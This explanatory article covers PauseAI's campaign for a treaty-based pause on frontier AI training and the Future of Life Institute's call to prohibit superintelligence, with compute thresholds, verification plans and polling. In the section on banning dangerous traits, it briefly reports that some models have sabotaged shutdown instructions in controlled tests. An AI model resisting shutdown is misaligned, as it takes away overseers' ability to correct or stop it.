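# PauseAI's demand for a pause on frontier AI training, and the campaign to ban superintelligence

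## What PauseAI and PauseAI US are

PauseAI is an international federation of campaign groups. Its members want governments to halt the training of the most powerful general-purpose AI systems until people know how to build them safely and can keep them under democratic control. Joep Meindertsma, a software entrepreneur, founded it in Utrecht, the Netherlands, in May 2023. PauseAI US is a legally separate American organisation led by its founder, Holly Elmore. Both groups campaign for an international treaty.

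People in both organisations fear that advanced AI could cause human extinction or another catastrophe from which humanity would never recover. Researchers call this an existential risk. Meindertsma worries that companies are making AI more capable faster than researchers are learning to align it, or make it reliably pursue the aims its builders intend.

### Training runs, FLOP and superintelligence

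An AI model of this kind is a very large collection of numbers that turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Engineers start with more or less random numbers and have computers adjust them little by little, using enormous amounts of text and other data, until the outputs improve. The whole process is called a training run. The largest runs use many thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months.

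The size of a training run is usually measured by the total number of arithmetic operations the chips perform, counted in FLOP (one FLOP is one operation). If 10,000 chips each perform 10^15 operations a second for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, the total is 10^4 × 10^15 × 8.64 × 10^6, or about 8.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Real chips never work at full speed the whole time, so the true figure would be lower. Lawmakers can regulate large runs by setting a compute threshold, a number of FLOP above which a rule applies. They care about what the finished model can do, and FLOP is a rough proxy for that, but an inspector can estimate it before the model exists.

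A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. OpenAI's GPT-4 was a frontier model in early 2023 but is far from one now. Superintelligence means AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. PauseAI demands a halt to large training runs, while the Statement on Superintelligence, published by the Future of Life Institute in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on building superintelligence.

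### The letter of March 2023

The same institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, had made an earlier attempt in March 2023, when it published an open letter a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. The signatories asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 at once, for six months or longer. They also wanted independent audits before training, public money for safety research and official tracking of large concentrations of computing power. If the companies would not agree to a pause, the signatories wanted governments to impose one. More than 30,000 people signed, including Elon Musk and two of the best-known AI researchers, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

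Critics faulted the letter for different reasons. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, complained that it lacked most of the technical detail about where a pause was needed. Timnit Gebru, who researches the harms of existing AI, and others objected that it drew attention away from those harms and towards science fiction. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the danger of extinction from AI, thought six months was far too short and wanted a halt with no end date.

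No laboratory stopped. Altman said in April 2023 that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, but he said this to correct an early draft of the letter, not to comply with it. A year later, the Future of Life Institute observed that the companies had put vast sums into infrastructure for even larger training runs. Any company that stopped alone would have lost ground to its competitors, and the signatories could not make them all stop together.

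### From a request to a standing demand

Meindertsma kept asking for a pause, and he took the request to governments. He had worried about AI since reading *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book, and in the spring of 2023 he put his job as head of a software firm on hold. The first public action, according to PauseAI's *About Us*, was a protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels that May. Only a handful of people took part, federation staff members Matilda da Rui and Maxime Fournes recall in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, an appeal for funds from mid-2026. The new group demanded a pause that would last until its conditions were met, with no six-month limit.

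For the next two years PauseAI was mostly a network of volunteers who met on the chat service Discord and on weekly calls. Someone in a new country would start alone, handing out flyers or writing to politicians, and sometimes a national group formed around that person. Da Rui and Fournes call this early growth "a bit of a random walk". Groups sometimes ended because one or two people got busy or moved away. The network gained a legal entity on 13 February 2024, when the Dutch foundation behind it was established. PauseAI says the foundation's income comes from donations, grants and merchandise sales. The foundation's rules allow it to pay staff and freelancers but not its board.

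PauseAI first received money for two contractors, who helped to put on PauseCon, a training weekend for organisers, in London in June 2025. More than 50 people attended. In its September 2025 newsletter, PauseAI announced a grant from the Future of Life Institute. The newsletter does not give the amount, but it was enough for PauseAI to advertise four paid posts: a policy director, a community manager, and leaders for the British and French chapters. At that point the organisation counted just over 600 members and had chapters in 13 countries.

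The Future of Life Institute wrote the 2023 letter and funded part of PauseAI's expansion through the grant. A month after PauseAI announced the grant, the institute launched the rival (or complementary) demand for a ban on superintelligence. PauseAI's leaders therefore had a financial tie to the organization behind that campaign.

### The federation under Fournes

In December 2025, Fournes became chief executive of the central body, PauseAI Global, and Meindertsma moved to the board, which he chairs. Fournes had worked in deep learning for about ten years. He says he concluded in 2023 that the race to build superintelligence was the most urgent danger of the time, and he then worked for PauseAI full-time and unpaid for two years, mostly on building its French chapter.

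Before the change, about twenty people shared the leadership, and a different subset came to each meeting. A small paid executive now makes the decisions, and senior volunteers advise it through a council. In the Federation Charter of March 2026, Fournes and his colleagues also distinguished local groups from chapters (PauseAI Global, 2026). Local groups are informal gatherings that need approval to use PauseAI's resources. To become a chapter, a group must show that it can sustain campaigns and keep a core team together. Every chapter adopts the same values, public positions and code of conduct, which it can add to but not contradict. Chapters use the name under a licence that the central organisation can revoke.

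Da Rui and Fournes worry that a fast-growing movement could drift into general hostility to technology, or that people who favour violence could attach themselves to it. The licence is meant to give them a way to cut such a group off. It is hard to say how well this would work, because when they described it in mid-2026, the central organisation did not yet fully control the web domains and social media accounts that chapters depend on.

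By then the federation had more than fifteen national groups, and around 200 people a month were applying to volunteer, according to the organisation's own appeal to donors. The groups vary widely. The French chapter has more than a hundred paying members, employs its own staff and opened ten local groups in about half a year. Other chapters are just a few volunteers who have recently run their first or second event.

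Companies in the United States and China build nearly all frontier models, but the federation has no organised presence in Asia, and in America the PauseAI name belongs to a separate organisation. One reader of the appeal gave this as the main reason for not donating. The reader guessed, while admitting to having no evidence for the number, that a treaty would be about three times as likely to go through if American policymakers pushed for it than if Australian ones did. Volunteers from the Australian chapter answered that middle-sized countries trade with both powers and can propose terms that neither would have to treat as a surrender to the other. That may be right, but it makes the federation's route to a treaty indirect.

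### Money

PauseAI spent less than $600,000 from 2023 to mid-2026, or roughly $200,000 a year. Fournes puts the Future of Life Institute's spending in 2024 alone at $17 million, about 28 times that total. He uses the contrast partly to explain why the institute's statements attract so many more signatures.

Professional staff made the organisation more expensive to run. Da Rui and Fournes said it needed at least $300,000 a year to survive, 50% more than its past average. They hoped for about $1 million, which would pay for hires including a policy director, two more regional organisers and a fundraiser. In mid-2026 the organisation had enough money to last until October.

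Some of the cost was already shifting to the national chapters. Joseph Miller, who leads PauseAI UK, wrote in a fundraising post that the chapters were becoming separate legal entities that raise their own money. He put the UK chapter's costs at around £100,000 a year. PauseAI Global had paid all of them but could do so only until the end of June 2026, and the chapter had no money beyond that date when Miller wrote the post.

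The central body seems to have postponed its October deadline without removing it. When a volunteer asked what would happen if the money ran out, Fournes replied that PauseAI had just learned of a significant donation, which should add two months. If that did not lead to more, PauseAI would go back to being a volunteer-driven organisation. Two extra months would carry it to about December 2026, and it does not appear to have announced since then whether it has secured the rest of the funding. The chapters' activity is a poor guide to whether it has. Boero (2026), in *Une marche pour arrêter la course l’IA va traverser Paris*, reported that the French group had called a march for 14 November from the American embassy in Paris to the Chinese one, but that group has its own members and payroll and could carry on for some time if the central body closed.

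### PauseAI US

Holly Elmore founded PauseAI US to take the case for a pause to the public and elected officials through protests, local groups and visits to lawmakers. In *Holly Elmore*, a profile on the Future of Life Institute's website, she says that after the 2023 letter she saw that nobody was trying this approach. She came to the subject out of concern for animals as well as people, and in the profile she describes a duty to protect "sentient creatures".

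It is less clear why this needed a separate organisation. One practical advantage is that PauseAI US is a 501(c)(3), the American legal category for charities, so gifts from donors in the United States are tax-deductible. When readers of da Rui and Fournes's appeal asked why there were two bodies, a colleague left the question for Fournes, who knew the history. The federation's descriptions of PauseAI US do not quite agree either. *About Us* lists it among the network's national organisations and Elmore among the network's chapter leaders, but da Rui and Fournes open their appeal by warning that PauseAI US is "a distinct entity with a different leadership team and approach".

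PauseAI US had three staff in mid-2026: Elmore, Felix de Simone and Alvaro Cuba, who raises its money. Volunteers do most of the work, and the organisation says it has more than 50 local groups in 25 states. The Future of Life Institute has supported PauseAI US too, and its *PauseAI US* (2026) lists a recommended grant of $200,000. That is at least a third of what the international federation spent in its first three years. Even so, money is tight enough that PauseAI US ran a public appeal for $10,000 to buy software for tracking supporters' calls to Congress.

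PauseAI US also emphasises a different strategy from the federation's. Fournes and his colleagues want to build an organised body of voters whom politicians can count. Elmore's organisation says it expects most of its effect to come from shifting the Overton window, the range of policies that people regard as respectable to discuss. On this view, a blunt demand for a pause is useful even if no treaty follows, because it makes weaker safety laws look moderate.

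Outsiders often confuse these groups with each other and with Stop AI, a separate organisation. Goldman (2026) had to introduce both names to readers of the business magazine Fortune, in *Pause AI and Stop AI*, after an attack on Altman raised questions about activists against AI. A disclaimer was eventually not enough to separate PauseAI from PauseAI US, and in 2026 the federation publicly withdrew its endorsement of the American leadership in an email, which a recipient posted to the forum LessWrong under the title *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US*.

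## The training pause that PauseAI asks for

PauseAI sets out its demand in a short document, the PauseAI Proposal, which it has rewritten several times. Under the proposal, governments would agree on a treaty creating an agency, and companies would need the agency's permission to train or release general-purpose AI models above a certain size. The agency could approve the most powerful models only if someone could guarantee that they were safe.

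PauseAI thinks the United States, or even California alone, should start the pause right away, since nearly all the leading companies are there. But it doesn't expect any government to pause for long if others don't, so it wants a treaty.

### A treaty and an agency

In October 2024, PauseAI (2024) expected the treaty to come out of a summit like the AI safety summit Britain had hosted the year before, and it wanted every United Nations member to sign. Four months later it had less faith in summits, because none of the three it counted had produced anything legally binding. Ordinary treaties also take years to negotiate, so PauseAI (2025) asked for a new process that is fast, includes the United States and China, wins the support of all countries and gives no single country a veto.

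It is hard to see how one process could do all this. A treaty binds only the states that join it, so either the United States or China could make this one fail by staying out, whatever the voting rules. A rule against vetoes could at most keep a smaller country from blocking the others.

The agency would be based on the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that states are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. The AI agency would approve new training runs and the release of finished models, and hold regular meetings on the progress of safety research. PauseAI suggests that developers should have to ask permission to train models with more than one billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). That threshold is very low, since a model of that size can run on a phone. The agency would probably approve most requests to train models near that size, because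 the presumption against training starts at models a thousand times larger.

An agency like this would have a great deal of power. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* warns that many international schemes to restrain AI would concentrate power, especially if they let some approved development continue. PauseAI's proposal partly addresses this concern. The April 2026 version, which appears to be the current one, would let a large enough coalition of countries veto the release of a superhuman system even if it was safe (PauseAI, 2026). The coalition could also object to the instructions or values that the developers had given the system. This would stop one government from deciding for everyone, but it is "democratic control" only in a loose sense, since many of the governments with a vote would not be democracies.

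### Which training runs would stop

The October 2024 proposal covered general AI systems "more powerful than GPT-4". A system counted as more powerful if it had more than 10^12 parameters, was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, or was expected to exceed GPT-4's capabilities.

Engineers estimate training FLOP with a rule of thumb:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or a piece of a word. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to run the model (one multiplication and one addition) and about four more to calculate how to adjust the parameters.

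Suppose a company trains a model with 10^12 parameters on 10^13 tokens. The training takes 6 × 10^12 × 10^13 = 6 × 10^25 FLOP, six times the limit. Training a model with 10^11 parameters on the same text takes 6 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the limit. The company could train this smaller model on about 1.7 × 10^13 tokens before reaching the limit.

Suppose better algorithms halve the computing needed for the same performance each year. Matching the larger model would take 3 × 10^25 FLOP after one year, 1.5 × 10^25 after two and 0.75 × 10^25 after three. A company could then build an equally capable model and stay under the FLOP limit. The capability test is meant to close this gap: any run likely to produce a model that beats GPT-4 would need the agency's approval, however little computing it used.

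Capabilities are much harder to assess in advance than FLOP. Someone has to forecast what the model will be able to do, and a company that wants permission to train it has a reason to forecast low. Another approach is to keep lowering the FLOP limit. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* of its draft treaty gives that job to a technical body.

GPT-4 also became an awkward limit, because by 2026 companies had been selling better models for years. A treaty with that limit would now cover models that people already use. A company could not train a replacement for its current product, even a slightly weaker one, without a guarantee of safety. PauseAI did not specify in either the 2024 or the 2025 version whether existing products could stay on the market.

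### How the wording changed

In February 2025, PauseAI replaced "more powerful than GPT-4" in its headline demand with "the most powerful general AI systems". It gave no reason in the proposal, but GPT-4 was no longer at the frontier by then, and the new phrase does not go out of date.

The definition changed much less than the headline. PauseAI kept both numbers but replaced the comparison with GPT-4 with a score that inspectors could at least measure, 86% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. GPT-4 had scored 86.4%, so the threshold stayed almost the same, although someone who read only the headline might have expected a freeze at the level of the newest models.

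PauseAI has used the word "temporary" inconsistently. The headline of October 2024 asked for "a pause", while the one of February 2025 asked for "a temporary pause". In September 2025, PauseAI removed "temporary" from its one-sentence public statement for supporters to sign. Some people had read the word as a prediction that researchers would soon learn to build these systems safely. PauseAI said its position had not changed, but it offered the more than 700 people who had already signed a chance to withdraw their names. In March 2026, the index of its website still described the proposal as PauseAI's plan for a "temporary pause".

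Only that one word of the statement changed. In their mid-2026 appeal, da Rui and Fournes describe the goal in much the same way, as a worldwide moratorium on training the most capable systems, with verification and a permanent body to enforce it.

### Checking for secret training runs

PauseAI considers its plan enforceable because only a few companies can make the specialised chips that large training runs need. An agency could record chips as they leave the factory and track where they go. Inspectors could visit chip factories, data centres and AI developers, while others watched for unusual electricity use or traced payments. The agency would also reward whistleblowers. PauseAI's *The Feasibility of a Pause* compares these measures to the way governments track the materials for nuclear weapons.

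The comparison holds for now, but it gets weaker as training gets cheaper. PauseAI expects that someone will eventually be able to train a potentially superintelligent model for a few thousand dollars, perhaps on a home computer. Counting chips in data centres would not help much then. PauseAI therefore proposes limiting the publication of more efficient training algorithms and considering limits on the power of computer hardware, including new kinds such as quantum computers. These measures would be far more intrusive than a rule about a few giant training runs, and the pause would depend on them more the longer it lasted.

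PauseAI exempts narrow AI, meaning systems for one kind of task, and gives the example of image recognition for diagnosing cancer. Training such a system rarely takes close to 10^25 FLOP. If it did, the agency would have to judge whether the system was really narrow, because it could not tell from the numbers alone.

Two smaller measures would not need a treaty. PauseAI would ban companies from training on copyrighted material and hold them liable for crimes that people commit with their models.

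### When the pause would end

Under the proposal, training could resume once its safety was guaranteed. Before release, a finished model would still have to pass tests by independent experts, who would look for dangerous capabilities, partly by trying to make it misbehave. PauseAI warns against relying entirely on such tests. It also says that even a safe superintelligence would need strong democratic control, because it would be too powerful for one company or country to run.

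The pause might never end. PauseAI accepts that alignment may be unsolvable, in which case it would never allow anyone to train these systems. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, a sceptical essay, treats a lasting ban as a serious danger of any pause, since governments might not lift it until they could no longer enforce it. PauseAI can reply that a permanent ban is right if nobody ever finds a safe method. That reply doesn't cover a method that is fairly safe but not guaranteed to be. Engineers can't guarantee the safety of aeroplanes or bridges either, and PauseAI did not say in the 2024 or 2025 version how much risk would be acceptable.

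A long pause would also delay the benefits of AI, such as new medicines. PauseAI acknowledges this in *Pausing AI Development Might Go Wrong. How to Mitigate the Risks?* but thinks the chance of a catastrophe soon is already high enough to justify a pause. It borrows Stuart Russell's argument that people who don't know when a deadline is should do what would be best if it were as early as possible. That is good advice only if missing the deadline is much worse than stopping too soon. It probably is if the risk of extinction is substantial, but someone who thinks the risk is tiny has little reason to accept years of delay.

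### Why one company's halt is not enough

AI companies and PauseAI agree that one company will not end the race by stopping alone. In June 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said that a worldwide slowdown would "likely be a good thing" but that rivals would race ahead if only one company stopped, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic calls for global freeze in AI development* (2026). CNA's *Anthropic calls for pause of global AI development* (2026) summarised the company's view that a real pause would need several companies in several countries, above all the United States and China, to stop at the same time under rules that everyone could verify.

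A month later, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that competition puts every company and country under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the American government to support international work on the tools for a deliberate slowdown, which is much less than asking for a pause.

Companies sometimes halt their own training. In July 2026, Sam Altman said that a security breach had forced OpenAI to do so (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a delay of at least six weeks to the company's next model. Ortutay (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that no particular incident prompted the delay. Anthropic moved the start of pretraining, the first and largest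 stage of training, from November to January so that it could improve the model's alignment and its protection against theft. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, 2026).

The effect on the wider race is probably small. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, modelled the delay and estimated that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). That is about one day for every two or three weeks of waiting. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates this effect, but even twice the figure would be less than a week.

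One reason is that Anthropic did not stop its research, so its staff can keep looking for better methods while the big training run is on hold. Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, that for the first 14 days of each new frontier model it would not use the model for research on making AI more capable. Lifland expects this to matter more if the company keeps it up as progress accelerates. His median estimate is that it would then delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks.

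Outsiders cannot easily tell what the company gives up in a voluntary pause, either. One reader of StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have used its chips for later stages of training anyway. Olle Häggström, a mathematician who writes about AI risk, was scathing about the 14 days. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) compares Anthropic to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 kilometres an hour to 85 when the only safe choice is to stop.

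PauseAI's case for a treaty holds even if Anthropic is acting in good faith. Da Rui and Fournes think that some leaders keep racing only because they expect a worse outcome if they drop out, and that others are reckless. A treaty would let the first group stop together and would force the second group to stop as well.

### Objections to the pause

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He thinks that AI has great benefits, that it can be built safely, and that authoritarian states must not build it first.

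The last point is mainly about China. By Amodei's estimate, American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so an American pause of a year or two could let China take the lead. PauseAI answers that a treaty would stop China too. Lifland argues that the short lead is itself a reason to negotiate, because he expects that making superintelligence safe will take many years of slowdown, which a 12-month lead can't provide. He wants the United States to pause first, to gain time and to show China that it is serious. If China still insisted on racing, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing.

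The need for a treaty therefore depends largely on how long the safety work will take. If a few months are enough, the United States could use up part of its lead and manage without one. If the work takes ten years, no country can do it safely while others race. Nobody knows how long it will take, but PauseAI's position makes more sense the longer it takes. Whether China would accept inspections is a separate problem. The White House has taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomes, but a hotline is a much smaller step than letting foreign inspectors into data centres.

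Another objection is that companies no longer depend only on larger training runs, because they also improve models after pretraining, find better algorithms and let models spend more computing time on each answer. The estimate for Anthropic's delay supports this objection, since it suggests that a company can postpone a large run and lose very little if its other work continues. PauseAI's capability test and its requirement that releases be approved offer some protection. But PauseAI did not say, in the 2024 or 2025 version, whether further training of an existing model counts as a new run. A company could greatly improve a model it already had and use it internally without ever asking to release it.

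Continued research could also make the end of a pause dangerous. *We're Not Ready*, an essay on pauses and companies' own safety policies, considers a temporary ban on large training runs that leaves algorithms and hardware alone. When the ban ended, progress might be much faster than it would have been without a pause. Suppose again that the efficiency of algorithms doubles every year, and that the stock of chips does too. After three years, the largest possible run would have 8 × 8 = 64 times the effective compute of the largest at the start, and companies could make that jump all at once.

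This is a strong objection to a pause with a fixed end date, like the six months in the 2023 letter. It is weaker against PauseAI's plan, because the agency would approve runs one at a time and could make companies scale up gradually. PauseAI's limits on hardware and algorithms would also make the jump smaller. But none of this would help if the treaty collapsed, and the longer it had held, the more unused computing power it would leave behind. The same essay warns that badly enforced rules could drive cautious people out of AI development and leave it to the reckless.

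Governments might still refuse to sign such a treaty. One expert thought that slowing AI could be harder than negotiating the nuclear treaties of the Cold War, according to CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026). A less demanding treaty might have better chances. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review that cites PauseAI's proposal, recommends one in which a network of government institutes would audit models above a compute threshold. *New AI safety treaty paper out* explains that the institutes could pause development if they found the risks unacceptable. Companies could keep training until an auditor objected, so this treaty relies on auditors to spot the danger in time. Under PauseAI's plan, companies would have to stop until someone could guarantee safety.

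Da Rui and Fournes reply that believing a pause is impossible makes it so. This is partly right, since leaders who are sure that a treaty will fail won't push for one. But that doesn't show that a treaty would succeed if they tried. Da Rui and Fournes themselves think a pause needs public support, agreement among elites, political will in several major powers, a ready-to-use technical plan, and a movement able to act when a shocking event creates an opportunity. They expect PauseAI to help with the public support, the political will and the movement, and leave most of the rest to experts and policy organisations. They also describe the pause as a means of preventing catastrophe, and say they would back a better means if one came along.

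## The superintelligence ban and PauseAI's answer to it

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* appeared on 22 October 2025. It consists of a short preamble about the promise and dangers of AI, followed by the signatories' call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that it "will be done safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it.

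The Statement's conditions are close to PauseAI's, which are a guarantee of safety and democratic control. The Statement is a little more lenient about safety, since scientists could broadly agree to accept a small remaining risk. It is also much less specific, and does not specify who would impose the prohibition, who would decide whether scientists agree, or how to measure public support.

### Who signed, and why

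More than 800 people had signed at launch, according to Axios' *AI leaders push to pause superintelligence* (2025). They included Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of modern AI, as well as Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser. Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026) also lists five Nobel laureates, evangelical leaders, an adviser to the Pope and a retired chairman of the American Joint Chiefs of Staff.

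Members of the public could sign too, and the Statement had more than 15,000 signatures by that evening, according to the Future of Life Institute. The current total is unclear. In June 2026 the institute's list of open letters showed 134,015 signatures, but a month later the Statement's own website showed only 71,390, including 5,000 from a parallel petition. The institute has not explained the gap. Even the lower figure is more than twice the 31,810 signatures that the institute's *FLI Open Letters* records for the 2023 pause letter.

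The institute argues that people can have the AI they want without superintelligence. Hardin presents the prohibition as an alternative to slowing AI down, under which companies would build controllable tools for particular problems in health, energy or education. Johnnie Moore, one of the evangelical signatories, wants such tools developed rapidly. Stuart Russell says the Statement is not a ban "in the usual sense", because it only requires adequate safety measures for a technology that its developers think might cause human extinction. Someone who wants more AI could sign the Statement but might well refuse to sign a call for a pause.

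ControlAI, an organisation that briefs politicians on the risk of extinction, also campaigns against superintelligence by name. Its leader, Andrea Miotti, called for a global movement against superintelligence in a TIME article that PauseAI recommended to its supporters.

### PauseAI's response

The international federation welcomed the Statement in its November 2025 newsletter, *We screened an AI safety documentary in Parliament*. It called the demand "closely aligned" with PauseAI's own, said that many people in the organisation had signed, and urged readers to do the same.

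By mid-2026 the federation's leaders were describing their aim in almost the same terms as the Statement. Da Rui and Fournes write that humanity should not build superintelligent systems unless it knows how to keep them safe and under control. They chose a pause as the means because it would buy time directly, and because they think a movement needs "one clear, defensible demand".

That last reason supports a ban equally well, since "don't build superintelligence" is just as clear. In the discussion under the appeal, Fournes gives two better reasons to demand a pause. He argues that a precise demand makes it harder for politicians with other aims to take over the movement, and that a large movement should ask for the most foolproof policy available. He would still count an international AI agency, or just the capacity to pause, as progress.

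A commenter from CeSIA, a French AI safety organisation, thought PauseAI had a reputation problem. The Future of Life Institute had won far more support for a similar statement, and ControlAI also seemed better at getting signatures. The commenter wrote that people agreed AI should slow down but didn't seem to want to associate with PauseAI.

Fournes answered that the critic was confusing reputation with reach. The institute has far more money and better connections than PauseAI, and ControlAI's budget is about ten times as large. He also said that people like Bengio deliberately keep some distance from PauseAI's advocacy to protect their position in the middle. He thinks collecting signatures is shallower work than PauseAI's, which is to organise people who will take responsibility for the issue and persuade their friends.

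The signature counts partly support him. Just over 700 people had signed PauseAI's one-sentence statement by September 2025. The institute's 2023 letter, which also asked for a pause, got about 45 times as many signatures, and the institute's later call for a ban got two to four times as many as that letter. The comparison is rough because the institute's two appeals came out more than two years apart, but who was asking seems to have mattered much more than whether they asked for a pause or a ban.

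Bengio's case supports the same conclusion. He signed the 2023 letter, so the word "pause" can't be the whole reason he keeps his distance from PauseAI. But if prominent researchers avoid PauseAI because it is a campaign group, the problem is at least partly its reputation, which more money would not necessarily fix.

The groups work together despite the difference in wording. A co-lead of PauseAI Germany says in the same discussion that the chapter works closely with ControlAI and that both had just attended an event at the Bundestag, the German parliament. PauseAI also still demands a pause. In an appeal published around September 2026, when interest in AI safety surged, Fournes suggested asking Trump to negotiate a pause treaty with Xi Jinping and asking Britain to host a summit on such a treaty.

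Elmore and PauseAI US do not appear to have published a comparable response to the Statement. The federation's welcome can't stand in for theirs.

### Stopping superintelligence before it exists

A ban on superintelligence is of little use if it takes effect only after someone has built it. Regulators would have to stop some earlier system, and the Statement does not specify which. The definition also varies somewhat. The preamble defines superintelligence as outperforming all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks, while Hardin says "most". A system could meet Hardin's definition years before it met the preamble's.

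*AISN 65*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, reports that the policy analyst Dean Ball and others criticised the Statement for lacking detail on implementation, while the blogger Scott Alexander was among those who defended it. A short statement can reasonably leave such details for later, but they determine whether the ban differs from a pause.

The most developed answer comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned of extinction from AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Statement's prohibition could work in practice. The proposed treaty would forbid training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither.

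The upper limit is a tenth of the one in PauseAI's 2024 and 2025 proposals. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train and that OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10^24. People could keep using both models, but nobody could train another on that scale. PauseAI's FLOP limit would allow such training, although its capability test might not.

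The two plans' lower thresholds are nearly the same. Training a model with 10^9 parameters, the size above which PauseAI would make developers ask permission, uses 10^22 FLOP after about 1.7 × 10^12 tokens.

The limits are this low because nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous. If someone trained a model that could cause a catastrophe, governments would have to control everyone who runs it as well as everyone who trains new ones. Scher and colleagues therefore want AI development to stop before anyone builds a system that could automate AI research, since such a system might soon produce a superintelligence.

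Under the treaty, nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. If each chip averages 5 × 10^14 operations a second, the 16 together would pass 10^22 FLOP in about two weeks but would need four years to reach 10^24. Past trends suggest, however, that the computing needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. After two years, the same 16 chips could match the capability of today's 10^24 FLOP run in less than six months.

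The treaty would therefore restrict research into better training methods too. Inspectors would interview researchers, rely partly on whistleblowers, and check that permitted training runs used only approved methods. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea. They hope to keep the restrictions narrow and exempt applications such as self-driving cars, but they expect the halt might last decades.

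A superintelligence ban in this form is a training pause, and in several ways a stricter one than PauseAI's. It would also slow AI development, despite the promise that this need not happen. Companies could build narrow tools, but they could not train a better general assistant for doctors or teachers if that took more than 10^24 FLOP. The treaty proposal acknowledges that it would forgo some of the benefits of AI. The Statement's signatories never agreed to those terms, and some might not have signed if they had seen them.

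The two plans differ more over who would be in charge. Scher and colleagues would give control to an executive council that starts with just the United States and China, because a treaty is easier to adjust when few countries have to agree. PauseAI wants a process in which no single country has a veto. The council looks easier to set up, but it would give other countries much less say.

Lawmakers could instead ban systems with particular dangerous traits. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a set of principles published that March, rules out systems designed so that they can replicate themselves, improve themselves autonomously or resist being shut down. Such a ban would allow a large model with none of these traits. But inspectors usually can't identify a model's traits until after training. Some models have already sabotaged shutdown instructions in controlled tests, as the AI Policy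 Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) notes, so a strict reading of the ban might cover systems already on sale. If the ban were read loosely, a company could avoid it by saying that it never designed its model to resist shutdown.

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that combines these approaches. It would ban superintelligence, forbid a list of "precursor" traits, and pause advanced development. The combination makes sense if the ban states the purpose and the pause covers the time before anyone can test for the traits. But someone who supports only the ban would also have to accept the pause.

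### Which demand the public prefers

When the Statement came out, news reports cited 64% support among Americans but differed on what those people supported. Axios reported that 64% wanted an "immediate pause" on advanced AI, while Hardin reported that 64% thought superintelligence should not be developed until there was scientific agreement that it was safe and controllable. The two figures come from different questions in the same survey of 2,000 adults, described in Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025).

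For one question, the pollsters asked people to choose between positions on "superhuman AI", which they described as far better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. The 64% combines the 30% who said nobody should ever develop it with those who wanted to wait for proof that it was safe, so nearly half of the 64% wanted something stricter than the Statement. For the other question, the pollsters asked whether people supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until it was proven safe.

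The pause question was one of several about approaches to AI, and people could support as many as they liked. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 73% also supported slow, heavily regulated development, so many people must have supported both. Among people who work in AI, 52% supported unrestricted development, even though heavy regulation was the most popular approach in that group. These answers are better evidence of which approaches people would tolerate than of which one they would choose.

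Max Tegmark, the institute's president, overstated the survey's findings when he said that 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". Only 5% wanted companies to develop it as quickly as possible, but roughly another 11% would have left its development to normal business processes, and others were undecided.

Later polls used different questions again:

| Poll | What people considered | How they answered | Result |
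|---|---|---|---|
| Bryson Gillette, autumn 2025 | No superhuman AI, ever or until proven safe | Chose one of several positions | 64% |
| Bryson Gillette, autumn 2025 | Immediate pause on advanced AI until proven safe | Rated it on its own | 64% |
| *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, February 2026 | Superintelligence prohibited until proven safe | Compared opposing statements | 69% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | No smarter-than-human AI until companies can show control | Agreed or disagreed | 82% agreed, 8% disagreed |
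| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's | Chose between this and no regulation | 63% to 17% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | The same temporary ban | Chose between this and mandatory safety standards | 21% to 66% |

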